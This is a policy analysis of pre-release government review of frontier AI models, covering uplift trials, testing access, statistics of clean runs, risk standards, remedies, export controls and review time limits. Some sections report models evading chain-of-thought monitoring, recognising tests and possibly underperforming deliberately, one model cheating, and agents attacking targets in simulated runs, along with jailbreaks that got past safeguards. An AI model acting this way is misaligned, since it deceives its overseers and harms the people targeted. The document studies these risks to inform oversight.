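In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

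The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times as high.

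Other results favoured the AI group slightly. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

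This trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but too few people in either group finished to rule out that the models helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the 6.6% success rate, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, over three times as many as this one had.

The trial still shows that a reviewer who relied only on benchmark scores could easily overestimate what a novice would achieve with a model's help. Models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, but participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences and materials from them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

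A direct trial is too slow for a review that has to finish before launch. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the researchers published their results in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. A developer can release new models in that time, and the results are weak evidence of how much the new models would help.

The design also measures a model's uplift compared with the internet, rather than its marginal risk compared with existing models. To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to give the comparison group the best model already available. The difference between the groups would then probably be smaller, so the trial would need even more people to detect it.

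### The tests compared

| Test | Access needed | Time | What a worrying result means | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A version without refusals or classifiers, and a large token budget | Hours or days per run; months to build a new range | The model can do this under the conditions of the test | The model failed with this budget and these tools |
| Safeguards | The finished product, with all its protections on | Hours to find some jailbreaks; weeks or more for a thorough search | Someone can get past the safeguards, with more or less serious results | These testers found no way past them in the time they had |
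| Unsupervised behaviour | Tools, raw reasoning, and versions with and without safeguards | Weeks to build good scenarios | The model sometimes does this in similar situations | The model behaved well in these situations, or recognised the test |
| Uplift | Volunteers, a laboratory or other workplace, and a version without classifiers | Months | The model gives people real help with a dangerous task | Any help was too small for the trial to detect |

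### What outside testers get

Outside testers often have much less time than these tests require. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that some testers get no access before release, while others get more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

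Twenty business days is four weeks, so a test of that length would take up almost all of the 30 days in the American order. Testers could not build something like Zero Energy in that time. They would have to bring a finished test, and the developer would have to supply a working model on the first day.

The depth of access varies too. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning.
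- Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. These can make measurements more precise.
- White-box access lets testers examine the model's internal workings fully and retrain it, for instance to see whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill.

The researchers suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a significant jump in capability. They recommend white-box access in some cases, including when the decision to deploy depends on the results. A review that decides whether a model can be released is such a case, yet outside testers usually get only black-box access.

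Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Testers could leak trade secrets, or learn how the classifiers work and help attackers avoid them. A dishonest tester could even use the unprotected model for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a tester does, and interfaces that allow detailed tests without handing over the weights. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a launch.

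Testers may also lack the freedom to publish. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with answers to a questionnaire and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law that requires pre-release review could give testers a right to report to the reviewer, even if some details stayed secret.

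### How little a few runs can rule out

Suppose a tester runs a model ten times and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)^10. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten clean runs therefore can't rule out a model that fails about a quarter of the time. For larger samples, the 3/n rule given earlier for launches is close enough, so a hundred clean runs put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%. That is still high for a popular product, because a model failing at that rate would fail 30,000 times in a million similar tasks. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester would need about three million clean runs.

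The same arithmetic applies to successful attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which a model with a true success rate below about 78% would be unlikely to do. A small sample can therefore show that a model is dangerous even when it is far too small to establish safety.

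These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. The 50 runs in which Astra attacked 26 times came from only ten scenarios, each repeated five times. Runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, so these 50 runs provide less information than runs of 50 different scenarios would. A tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

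Computing costs do not always explain why samples are small. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 100 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, and testers could do many of them at once. But building the range took five months, and someone has to read long records to find out what the model did. Part of the work can be automated with optstop, a tool published by UK AISI that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise.

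### Models that recognise a test

Testing before release assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. But a model that can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently as a result. In April 2026 UK AISI described placing an AI agent in an isolated computer to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the research there.

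The problem appears to be getting worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Testers often read the chain of thought to check whether a model has recognised a test, so they may lose one of their main ways of detecting this.

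A clean test result is much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only about ten of 100 clean runs then reveal anything about how it behaves in use, so the highest failure rate compatible with the result is about 30%, instead of the 3% it would be if the model recognised no tests. If the model recognises every test, even a million clean runs provide no evidence about its behaviour outside them. A model that recognises a capability test could also deliberately underperform, and so appear less dangerous than it is.

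Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying its surroundings were simulated. It mentioned simulation more often than the earlier models did, which may explain part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%. Some of its reasons were wrong. In one run, it claimed that a 64-character string was fake because it had 63 characters. Astra also attacked targets it had earlier called real, so the researchers still consider its behaviour concerning.

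Testers can make their simulations more convincing. Souly and colleagues used a model to simulate the environment. They gave it tools to calculate details it had been getting wrong, and had it redo a response when Astra noticed a mistake. These changes reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. OpenAI also acknowledges a need for ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

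Another option is to monitor how a model behaves when staff use it for real work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and misbehaved in other ways, but METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had caught relevant incidents by monitoring its staff's use of the model and had reported them. METR would expect the same methods to catch worse tendencies too. It says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

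A developer could fairly complain that it can't win if both bad and good behaviour are grounds for concern. METR says that traditional pre-deployment testing can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean test result therefore deserves more weight if the reviewer can also see records of the model's everyday work inside the company, and those records show no misbehaviour.

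## Deciding to clear, restrict or block a model

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulated runs, but a reviewer can't decide from that figure alone whether OpenAI should have released the model. The reviewer also needs a standard for how much risk is too much and a choice of responses short of a ban. In the United States, the reviewer also needs a law that allows the decision.

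### Three standards of risk

Under an absolute standard, the reviewer blocks any model whose risk exceeds a set level, regardless of what else is on the market. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests that governments adopt a version of this standard, under which an agency could act against a model that, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards on.

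Under a marginal standard, the reviewer counts only the risk the release adds. Under an unreasonable-risk standard, the reviewer accepts a risk if the benefits justify it. Helen Toner of CSET told Axios that companies should have to make sure they aren't taking unreasonable risks.

The three standards can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack next year is 4% with the models already available. Suppose also that if a developer releases a new model, there is a 3% chance that attackers will use it in such an attack. Most of them would otherwise have used another model, so the overall chance rises only to 4.2%.

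- A reviewer with an absolute limit of 1% per model would block the release.
- A reviewer who lets each release add up to half a percentage point would clear it.
- A reviewer who weighs benefits would multiply the added 0.2 points by the damage. If an attack would cost $50 billion, the release adds $100 million of expected harm. At the $10 million a day assumed in the earlier worked example, the public gains that much from the model in ten days, so this reviewer would clear it too.

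An absolute limit is the easiest to publish in advance, and a developer can't avoid it by pointing to a careless rival. But it may keep a model off the market even when that barely reduces the danger. A marginal test avoids this problem, but the reviewer has to know what other developers' models can do. Weighing benefits best fits the purpose of review, but it requires an estimate of the model's value, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

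### Fable 5 under the three standards

Anthropic defended Fable 5 on grounds of marginal risk, arguing that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities. In its statement of 12 June, it added that those models could do so without anyone bypassing their safeguards. That is the right comparison for a test of marginal risk, because an attacker who switched to a rival's model would face that model's ordinary safeguards. The official who said that any model at Mythos's level had to go through the administration was applying something closer to an absolute threshold.

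The choice of standard matters less here than the facts about the bypass.

| Standard | If the bypass exposes only minor flaws | If it unlocks Mythos-level hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | Clear, unless the limit is very low | Restrict or block |
| Marginal risk | Clear, because other models do the same | Restrict or block until other models catch up |
| Unreasonable risk | Clear | Depends on how much defenders gain and how fast Anthropic can repair the safeguards |

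If Anthropic was right about the bypass, Fable passes all three tests. If the officials were right, Fable fails the marginal test as well, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at hacking than any other model. A trial of the bypass on tasks that only Mythos can do would have shown which side was right, but neither side reported one.

The two sides also said little about benefits. Anthropic objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but the number of users doesn't measure what they lost.

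### How small steps add up

The marginal standard has a serious weakness because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the illustration, suppose six developers each release four models in a year, and each model adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an attack. All 24 models pass the half-point limit, so reviewers have no grounds to stop any of them, but the chance of an attack rises from 4% to 13.6% by the end of the year.

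When two equally dangerous models are available, withdrawing only one achieves almost nothing, so each developer can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference. Withdrawing both might remove most of the danger. Adam Gleave, chief executive of the safety research company FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Although a developer can use that point as an excuse, it also gives regulators a reason to treat equivalent models alike.

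A reviewer could instead compare every new model with those available on a fixed date, or cap the total risk that all releases may add each year. Neither works perfectly. If someone has already published an open-weight model that exceeds the fixed baseline, holding back a closed model of the same strength does little good.

The best arrangement probably combines an absolute ceiling with a marginal test. The reviewer uses the marginal test for ordinary decisions and reviews all models at a given level together once the total approaches the ceiling.

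### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

Test results often prove neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. When samples are small, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Ten test runs without a failure, for example, are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from zero to about 26%. With that result, the model would be released if the government had to show that the rate is above 1%, but not if the developer had to show that it is below 1%.

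A simple calculation suggests where to put it. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous, C the harm from clearing a dangerous model, and D the harm from holding a safe one. Clearing the model costs q × C on average, and holding it costs (1 − q) × D. Assuming that a hold averts the harm, the reviewer should hold the model if

q > D / (C + D)

The 60-day hold in the worked example costs $600 million. If a dangerous model would do $33 billion of harm, the reviewer should hold the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 1.8%. In practice, the developer must then prove that the model is safe. If the harm would be $1 billion, the reviewer should be at least 37.5% sure that the model is dangerous before holding it. A fair rule would therefore put the burden of proof on the developer only for the most severe dangers, and on the government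 for the rest.

In June the government acted before arguing its case. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of this, which is that if officials concluded that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access and examine the technical merits afterwards. That is reasonable in an emergency, but Commerce had no duty to finish the examination by a set date or to show its evidence to anyone independent.

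The burden of proof can also shift over time. A credible report might justify a brief hold even if the evidence is weak, but the government would then have to produce stronger evidence or lift the hold. Similarly, Anthropic's framework would let the agency impose a provisional remedy if a catastrophe seems imminent, but the remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

### Safety cases and how to attack them

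When the burden falls on the developer, it can present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a release is safe enough. A safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each, so the reviewer can see which claim fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how to restrict dangerous models, Mark and Scher (2025) expect approval rules to require a safety case for release before development begins.

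Anthropic didn't call its 12 June statement a safety case, but the statement contains the outline of one. The overall claim is that Fable's risks are comparable to those of existing models. Three smaller claims support it:

1. Thousands of hours of testing found no universal jailbreak.
2. The remaining jailbreaks are either narrow or very expensive to produce.
3. Monitoring detects and stops successful attacks quickly. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can study jailbreaks.

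A reviewer can start by asking who tested the model, what methods they used, and how much of the testing covered the final version. Amazon's report is a good reason to press for answers, though it doesn't refute the claim about universal jailbreaks.

The reviewer can then accept the evidence but still question the conclusion drawn from it. Even if every known jailbreak is narrow, an attacker might combine several, using one for each stage of an attack, much as CAISI combined flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

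Safeguards that look independent may also fail together. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and a separate monitor also misses one in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one request in 10,000 gets past both, but if the same tricks defeat both, one in 100 does. A developer that multiplies the two rates has to show that tricks that defeat one safeguard usually fail against the other.

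Omissions are harder to spot because the developer writes the safety case as an advocate, and a reviewer who checks only the claims it makes may never think of the missing ones. Anthropic's outline, for example, covers misuse by customers but not theft of the weights or the model's own behaviour in internal use. Someone on the reviewer's side should therefore write down possible routes to harm before reading the developer's argument. The reviewer should also record each objection and the developer's answer, since an unanswered objection gives a clear reason for a condition or a refusal.

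### Remedies from light to heavy

A reviewer who finds a problem doesn't have to choose between release and a ban.

| Remedy | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The risk is small, or others can protect themselves if they know about it | California's reports on catastrophic risk |
| Added safeguards | The developer can block a specific dangerous use | Fable's new classifier |
| Limited users | The model helps known defenders but is risky in strangers' hands | The approved list for Mythos 5 |
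| Delay | Testers or defenders can use the extra time | The 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited and public releases |
| Withdrawal | The danger is severe and no lighter remedy would work soon enough | The suspension of both Anthropic models |

Anthropic proposes letting an agency fine a developer that deploys a model with inadequately controlled risks, or bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects a violation. The agency could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases. Barring the next model makes sense if a developer has skipped an evaluation, but it does nothing about a dangerous model already in use.

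The government applied its remedies to Anthropic in roughly the reverse order, beginning with what amounted to withdrawal. Starting with the heaviest remedy is defensible if the danger is immediate and unclear, but officials should explain why a lighter one wouldn't work. A middle course would have been to send all of Fable's security-related requests to an older model while Anthropic built the classifier. This would have inconvenienced many programmers, and it's uncertain how quickly Anthropic could have done it.

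In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a more direct power to shut down models in the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They introduced the bill after the attack on Hugging Face, where the danger came from a developer's own tests. This power could help in such a case, but not with open-weight models.

### What the federal proposals would allow

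Two days before the suspension, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model with "unacceptable risks".

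The framework that Anthropic published with the essay is more cautious. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic offers several options for enforcement. In the most restrained, the agency couldn't rely on its own view of the risk. It could act only if

- the developer hadn't completed or published the required documents and evaluations;
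- the evaluator was not independent or qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Even then, it would have to sue for a remedy. The rule on time and access is valuable because some outside testers have had less than a week with a new model. An evaluator given so little time could report that the evaluation was inadequate, and the agency could act on that report without proving the model is dangerous.

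Under this framework, however, the agency might act only after a model's launch, because the evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which might be almost six months old, and the developer would publish a system card when it deployed the model. The developer would choose the evaluator unless the government assigned one. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests random assignment, particularly in high-stakes cases.

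Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The thresholds would exempt small developers, which weakens that charge, but the rules would still be a greater burden on a developer just above the cutoff than on Anthropic. OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would give its evaluator no power to block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

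Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who refused could not deploy their models, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently still release a model with alarming test results.

Representative Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

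The Congressional Research Service describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft that would outline transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. Its summary does not mention any power to block a release.

| Proposal | Standard | Decider | Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Unacceptable risk in four areas, after a third-party assessment | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Fines, a bar on further models, or restriction of a released model | A company proposal, not a bill |
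| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Participation in federal testing, with no pass mark | Department of Energy | No deployment without participation; fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced in September 2025; lapses in January unless enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | The government, after tests by independent verification organisations | Block on release | Under revision by Trahan |
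| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Assessment and security testing; no blocking threshold in the official summary | Not given in the summary | None given in the summary | A discussion draft when the Service described it in July |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by then. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law that President Trump opposed would need votes from about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

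### Export controls as a substitute

Without a law of this kind, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export controls. He sent an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Commerce had never used one this broadly, to cover every foreign national.

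Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the restriction novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied the restriction to all foreigners and didn't say what military use the models would serve. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

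It is harder to decide whether using a model counts as exporting it. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a person who sends Fable a prompt sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

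Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The argument for control is much stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them the weights probably is a release.

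Under another theory, which Harvard Law Review credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, particular answers from a model could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the dispute about release because users plainly receive the answers. But Lutnick's letter covered whole models and did not identify any such answers.

Export controls are also poorly suited to restricting a domestic launch, because they restrict foreigners. A developer that could check its users' nationality might comply with a similar letter and still serve every American, including criminals. Nationality is a poor basis for deciding who gets a model if officials fear that members of the public will misuse it.

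Free-market advocates and former export-control officials have criticised the directive. The R Street Institute calls it the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reports. Lutnick's wording supports R Street's point, because he wrote when lifting the controls that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

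No court has settled these questions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued the US government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

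### The rule against prior restraint

A law written for the purpose would avoid the argument about exports but could still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. An influential opinion in the case would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

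Courts apply a less strict test to licensing schemes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still struck down the procedure. It held that the censor must decide promptly or go to court, that the censor carries the burden of proof, and that a court must be able to rule quickly. In other cases, courts have also required clear standards for officials, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

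These rules apply to a review gate only if releasing a model is speech. The nearest precedent is *Bernstein*, which also concerned export licences. The government required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the source code was speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also found that the licensing rules lacked the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The panel didn't extend this protection to compiled code, which only computers are meant to read. The ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew it for a rehearing that never took place.

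Mark and Scher, who favour approval rules, expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech because people write and discuss them, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. A developer could reply that researchers study published weights and learn from them, as cryptographers learned from the Snuffle encryption code. The case for protection may be strongest for a model's answers. Mark and Scher think courts would treat these as the user's speech, and the Supreme Court has also protected the right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda. Users might therefore have a claim against a block even if the developer has none.

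How courts would judge a review then depends on what the reviewer tests. If a rule targets what software does, courts usually ask whether the rule serves an important public interest, and Mark and Scher note that courts have upheld restrictions on software for making untraceable guns. If a rule targets particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, the government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher believe a biological danger could meet that test, citing a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. They are less confident about loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative.

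The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech or whether the First Amendment protects a language model's answers. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection and include the safeguards from the start. A review limited to a few named dangers is much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that also lets officials object to the political content of a model's answers.

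### Reasons and appeal

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation to create approval rules, because under the major questions doctrine, courts don't let an agency claim a power of great economic and political importance based on vague wording in an old law. They also recommend that the law define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that it's clear when a refusal takes it away and requires fair procedure.

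The June letter left out almost everything that the reasons for a block should include. Just Security called on Commerce to explain the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models were likely to face the same restriction. A reviewer should also have to name the standard it applied and say why a lighter remedy wouldn't be enough. Some evidence will be secret, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers. The reviewer could publish a summary and give the full version to the developer's security-cleared staff and to a judge.

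The review process should also protect developers from unequal treatment. Rozenshtein described the directive as a "standardless export letter" sent while Anthropic was still fighting its Pentagon blacklisting in court. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards and forbid it from favouring or punishing a developer on unrelated grounds. A developer could enforce that rule only if it could see how the agency had treated its rivals, which is another reason to publish decisions.

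An appeal has to go to someone who can overrule the reviewer. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it can't easily ask a court whether the evidence justified the decision. A law that requires pre-release review should let companies ask a court to decide that.

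The appeal also has to be quick. Legion sued 11 days after Lutnick's letter, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any judge had ruled. A developer that urgently wants its product back has a strong reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did, instead of suing. Congress could require the agency to seek a court's approval for any hold beyond a short initial period, so that a judge would examine the evidence even if the developer did not sue.

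## Setting the time limit

A rule that limits how long a reviewer can hold a model has to specify the number of days, when the count begins, what pauses it, who can extend the limit, and what happens to the model if the reviewer hasn't decided by the end. The 30-day window in President Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register, has a length and an end point, which is the release to trusted partners. De Mooy argues that the delay of GPT-5.6 exposed the gaps, because nobody outside the talks could tell when the count had started, what would justify an extension, or what would happen if time ran out.

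### The parts of a review clock

The time limit could run from when a developer announces a model, when it hands over a working copy, or when the reviewer accepts a complete package. If it runs from the working copy, testers who wait until day 10 for a version without refusals lose about a third of a 30-day review. Running it from the complete package avoids this, but a reviewer could then stall by calling every package incomplete. A published list of what the package must contain, and a deadline of a few days for the reviewer to accept it or object, would prevent most of this stalling.

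Reviewers also need to be able to pause the clock while waiting for an answer, or a developer could reply slowly until time runs out. With a pause, if a reviewer asks a question on day 20 of a 30-day review and the developer takes two weeks to answer, the review ends on day 44. The pause should cover only information that the developer holds, because there wouldn't really be a time limit if reviewers could also pause the clock when their own staff are busy.

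An extension lengthens the review even if the developer has answered every question, so the rule has to specify who can grant one and how often. It also has to cover changes to the model during the review, since replacing a classifier on day 25 would make part of the earlier testing obsolete.

If the reviewer has not reached a decision when the time limit expires, De Mooy wants release to be the default. To restrict the model for longer, the government would have to name a legal power and state its reasons. De Mooy would also limit the possible decisions to five: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power.

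### Clocks in other fields

American law has several review clocks, and their defaults differ. The table gives the main rule for each.

| Review | What starts the clock | Length | What stops or extends it | If the reviewer hasn't decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mergers | Completed filings from both companies | 30 days; 15 for a cash tender offer | A request for more information; after that, only a court | The deal can close, but the government can still challenge it |
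| Foreign investment | The committee accepts a written notice | 45 days, then up to 45 more for an investigation | 15 extra days in extraordinary cases; the president then has 15 days to decide | No automatic clearance; the government can still order the deal undone |
| New drugs | The FDA files the application | 180 days by statute; longer targets under fee agreements | Agreement with the applicant | The drug stays off the market |
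| New chemicals | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives the notice | 90 days | Up to 90 more days for good cause | The chemical stays off the market, and the agency refunds the fee |
| Encryption products | The Commerce Department registers a complete request | 30 days | A "hold without action" | The company can export |

The merger rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* set an initial wait of 30 days. During that time, officials can ask for more information, which extends the wait until up to 30 days after the companies supply it. Companies that find the request too burdensome can petition a senior official who isn't directly responsible for the case. Only a federal court can extend the wait again, but officials can end it early. Under the rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a filing in the wrong format is deficient as a whole.

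Letting a merger proceed when the time limit expires is a reasonable default because most deals are harmless and the government can still sue. A court can break up a merged company, although this is difficult.

Foreign-investment review is meant to protect national security, so clearance depends on a finding by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies. Many buyers can legally close a deal without that finding, but they risk being ordered to sell the business later. When the committee needs more time, companies often withdraw a filing and resubmit it, so a review can last much longer than the statutory limit.

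For drugs, the default when the FDA doesn't respond depends on how many people are exposed. A company can start a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, because a trial involves a limited number of people who have consented and whom doctors are monitoring. Selling the drug to the public requires approval, however long that takes.

Before 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA took no action within 90 days, so a chemical could reach the market because officials had been too slow. Congress changed the law that year to require the agency to make a finding before production starts. Most reviews have since taken longer than 90 days, and the refund for a late review does little to make up for the delay in selling a product.

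The export rules for encryption are the closest parallel to a review of an AI model that can hack. They cover "network penetration tools", meaning encryption products that can attack or disrupt networks, and a coordinator at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters, reviews the requests. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, explains in *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* that a company can export after 30 days unless the bureau has told it otherwise. For many products, the company can sell to customers in approved countries as soon as it submits the request.

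That default suits a trade in which most products are routine and the government can limit who buys them. BIS can also demand more information after the 30 days and revoke a company's permission if the company doesn't reply within 14 days, though BIS can't retrieve copies already sold. The wait can exceed 30 days, since officials can put a request on hold for any reason necessary to classify the product accurately, and days on hold don't count. Companies need a new review if they change the cryptography, but not for an ordinary patch.

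These cases suggest choosing the default by how much harm a wrong release could do before anyone can reverse it. The rule given earlier for holding a model, q > D / (C + D), supports this. Suppose that finishing an overdue review would take another 30 days and cost the public $300 million, as in the worked example. If a dangerous model would do $33 billion of harm, the reviewer should keep holding it if the chance of danger exceeds about 0.9%. If the harm would be $1 billion, the chance has to exceed 23%. Release is therefore a sensible default for a hosted model whose likely failures are moderate, and continued hold is a sensible default for an open-weight model or one that has already shown a skill that could cause a catastrophe.

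### From 90 days to "up to 30"

President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May 2026. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that one version gave the government up to 90 days with a model before launch, while some AI companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony, saying the order "gets in the way" and could have been a "blocker".

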